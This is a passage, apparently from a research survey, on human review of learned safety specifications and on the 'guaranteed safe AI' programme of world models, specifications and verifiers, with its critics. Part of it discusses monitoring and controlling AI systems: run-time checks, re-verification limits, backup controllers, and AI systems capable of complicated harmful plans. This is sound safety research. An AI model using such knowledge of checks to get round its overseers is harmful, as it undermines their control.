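Under the two-move rule, the player makes a move that creates two separate threats and leaves the opponent with none. The rule is short and saves the player from working through the possible replies. The one-move rule saves no effort, because a player can just look for the winning move. Ai and colleagues suggest that participants learned only part of the three-move rule, and none could describe that strategy well afterwards. From the written descriptions, they estimated that general participants could handle about two clauses and students about four.

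The evidence for these limits is weak, because only 13 students took part and three earlier experiments with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect. The participants also had to play from memory, whereas a reviewer can keep the rules in view. A specification with more than four clauses may therefore still be reviewable. But the more clauses there are, the harder it is for a reviewer to work out how they interact.

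An experiment closer to a reviewer's job gave worse results. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) asked 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, to judge whether specifications for an agent playing capture the flag on a grid would keep the agent out of harm and let it complete its task. On average, 45% of their answers were correct, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Participants tended to approve what they saw, so they were more accurate on valid specifications than on invalid ones.

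The specifications were in signal temporal logic, the language of *EvoPlan*'s learned constraints, so the result does not transfer directly to logic programs. The tendency to approve is still worrying, because a reviewer's main job is to reject faulty specifications. Familiarity with formal methods and level of education both affected accuracy. Siu and colleagues recommend better presentation and training, which they want researchers to test before claiming that formal specifications are interpretable.

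Translating the rules into plain language does not necessarily help people. In 2025, Muggleton and colleagues used ILP to learn a strategy for finding faults in electrical circuits, and used language models to explain it. The strategy chooses the test that comes closest to splitting the possible faults in half. They analysed results from 144 people: 62 received the generated explanations, 42 received short explanations written by experts, and 40 received none. The groups did not differ significantly on circuits or on either of two related tasks.

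Among the 56 participants who did well on their first question, those given the experts' explanations chose better circuit tests than those given no explanation. The generated explanations gave this group no such advantage. This comparison was exploratory and needs to be confirmed in a new experiment. Language models acting as judges had rated the generated explanations above the handwritten templates of earlier studies, but some highly rated explanations contained a critical error because they ignored the circuit's structure. The researchers checked for such errors before the trial, and anyone who gives reviewers a generated summary of safety rules would have to do the same.

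The order in which people see the rules may also affect how well they understand them. Ai and Langer (2022) report in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* that novices understood a sorting algorithm better when they learned its parts in order of increasing complexity. A long specification could likewise begin with the definitions that the other rules use.

Developers can also measure how well their reviewers do by asking them to predict what the rules would decide in new cases, or by inserting known faults and counting how many they find. If reviewers find 12 of 20 inserted faults, the developer can estimate that they miss about 40% of real ones, though real faults may be harder to spot than artificial ones.

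### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse (who also worked on the 2021 proposal) and colleagues propose a broader programme, guaranteed safe AI, which aims to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence, and compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theoretical understanding later reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

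The programme has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check.

Most of the ILP systems described above have no world model, though model-based shields do. Without one, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, such as whether the system ever deletes an unapproved file, and not the outcomes, such as whether somebody loses a week's work.

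Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if it succeeded.

| Level | Source of the specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | There is none. |
| 1 | Human judges assess the system by intuition. |
| 2 | People write it in ordinary language, and an opaque AI system interprets it. |
| 3 | People write formal rules for a few limited properties. |
| 4 | The rules are in logic, but neural networks determine what some of the concepts mean. |
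| 5 | AI generates the specification from parts that people have audited. |
| 6 | People write formal rules for comprehensive properties. |
| 7 | The specification covers everything people might want in every context. |

ILP rules that people have reviewed would probably belong at level 5 if their predicates are ordinary programs, and at level 4 if neural networks supply the predicates.

Dalrymple and colleagues see serious difficulties in learning specifications from data. They mainly discuss reward learning, which infers a numerical reward from human behaviour or judgements. Most data sources cannot uniquely identify the right reward, even with unlimited data. Many methods are also very sensitive to assumptions about how people produced the data, and people usually cannot interpret the learned reward. ILP helps with interpretation, at least for short programs, but it does not remove the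 ambiguity.

To address these problems, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could criticise proposed specifications and find cases on which two candidates disagree. In the file task, labelling the deletion of a small system file similarly helps to choose between the two rules. They also suggest conservative specifications, which forbid some harmless behaviour to exclude all dangerous behaviour. An ILP user could move in this direction by penalising missed unsafe examples more than false alarms.

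### Critics and replies

Much of the criticism concerns the world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to complete sets of symbolic rules. He doubts that, even with such rules, anyone could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove strong guarantees about the real world. *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar point about biology, where the function of much human RNA is still unknown. It supports using AI to produce verified software, but not as a substitute for other AI safety work.

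Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. They reply that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes those assumptions explicit. It can also include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a system proved safe within the model stays safe for $n$ real steps with probability at least

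$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this gives 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. The formula accounts for errors in the model, but it also supports Dickson's concern, because a long-running agent would need an extremely accurate model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limiting how long a system may run before someone verifies it again, and monitoring it for signs that the model is wrong. A backup controller would then take over, since switching off a moving car's controller would be dangerous.

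They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated harmful plans reliably would need an accurate understanding of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because the system needs to understand only enough to make one plan work, while a proof of safety has to cover every harmful effect that the specification rules out. The system's understanding may also be in a form that no verifier can use.

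Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) raise a more theoretical objection in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*. They define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, a trusted system as one that is assumed to be safe, and artificial general intelligence as a system that always matches or exceeds human capability. They conclude that no system can satisfy all three definitions. These definitions are very strict, and the result does not prevent a developer from proving that a run-time check blocks every unapproved deletion.

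Supporters of formal verification expect proofs to take much less work as AI improves at mathematics. Dalrymple and colleagues propose training an AI system to translate informal mathematics into formal statements and prove them, with a conventional program checking each proof. People would then have to trust only the small checking program. This could make it much easier to prove that a system obeys its rules, but it would not show that the rules are right.

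In the short term, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend simpler targets, such as computers that provably reject every login without valid credentials, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A synthesiser could reject a fixed list of sequences without a complete model of biology, but it would have to predict biological effects to reject every harmful sequence, including new ones. People can write the login rule and the fixed list by hand, so neither needs ILP. When people can recognise a property but cannot write it down, it is much harder to show that the rules are right.
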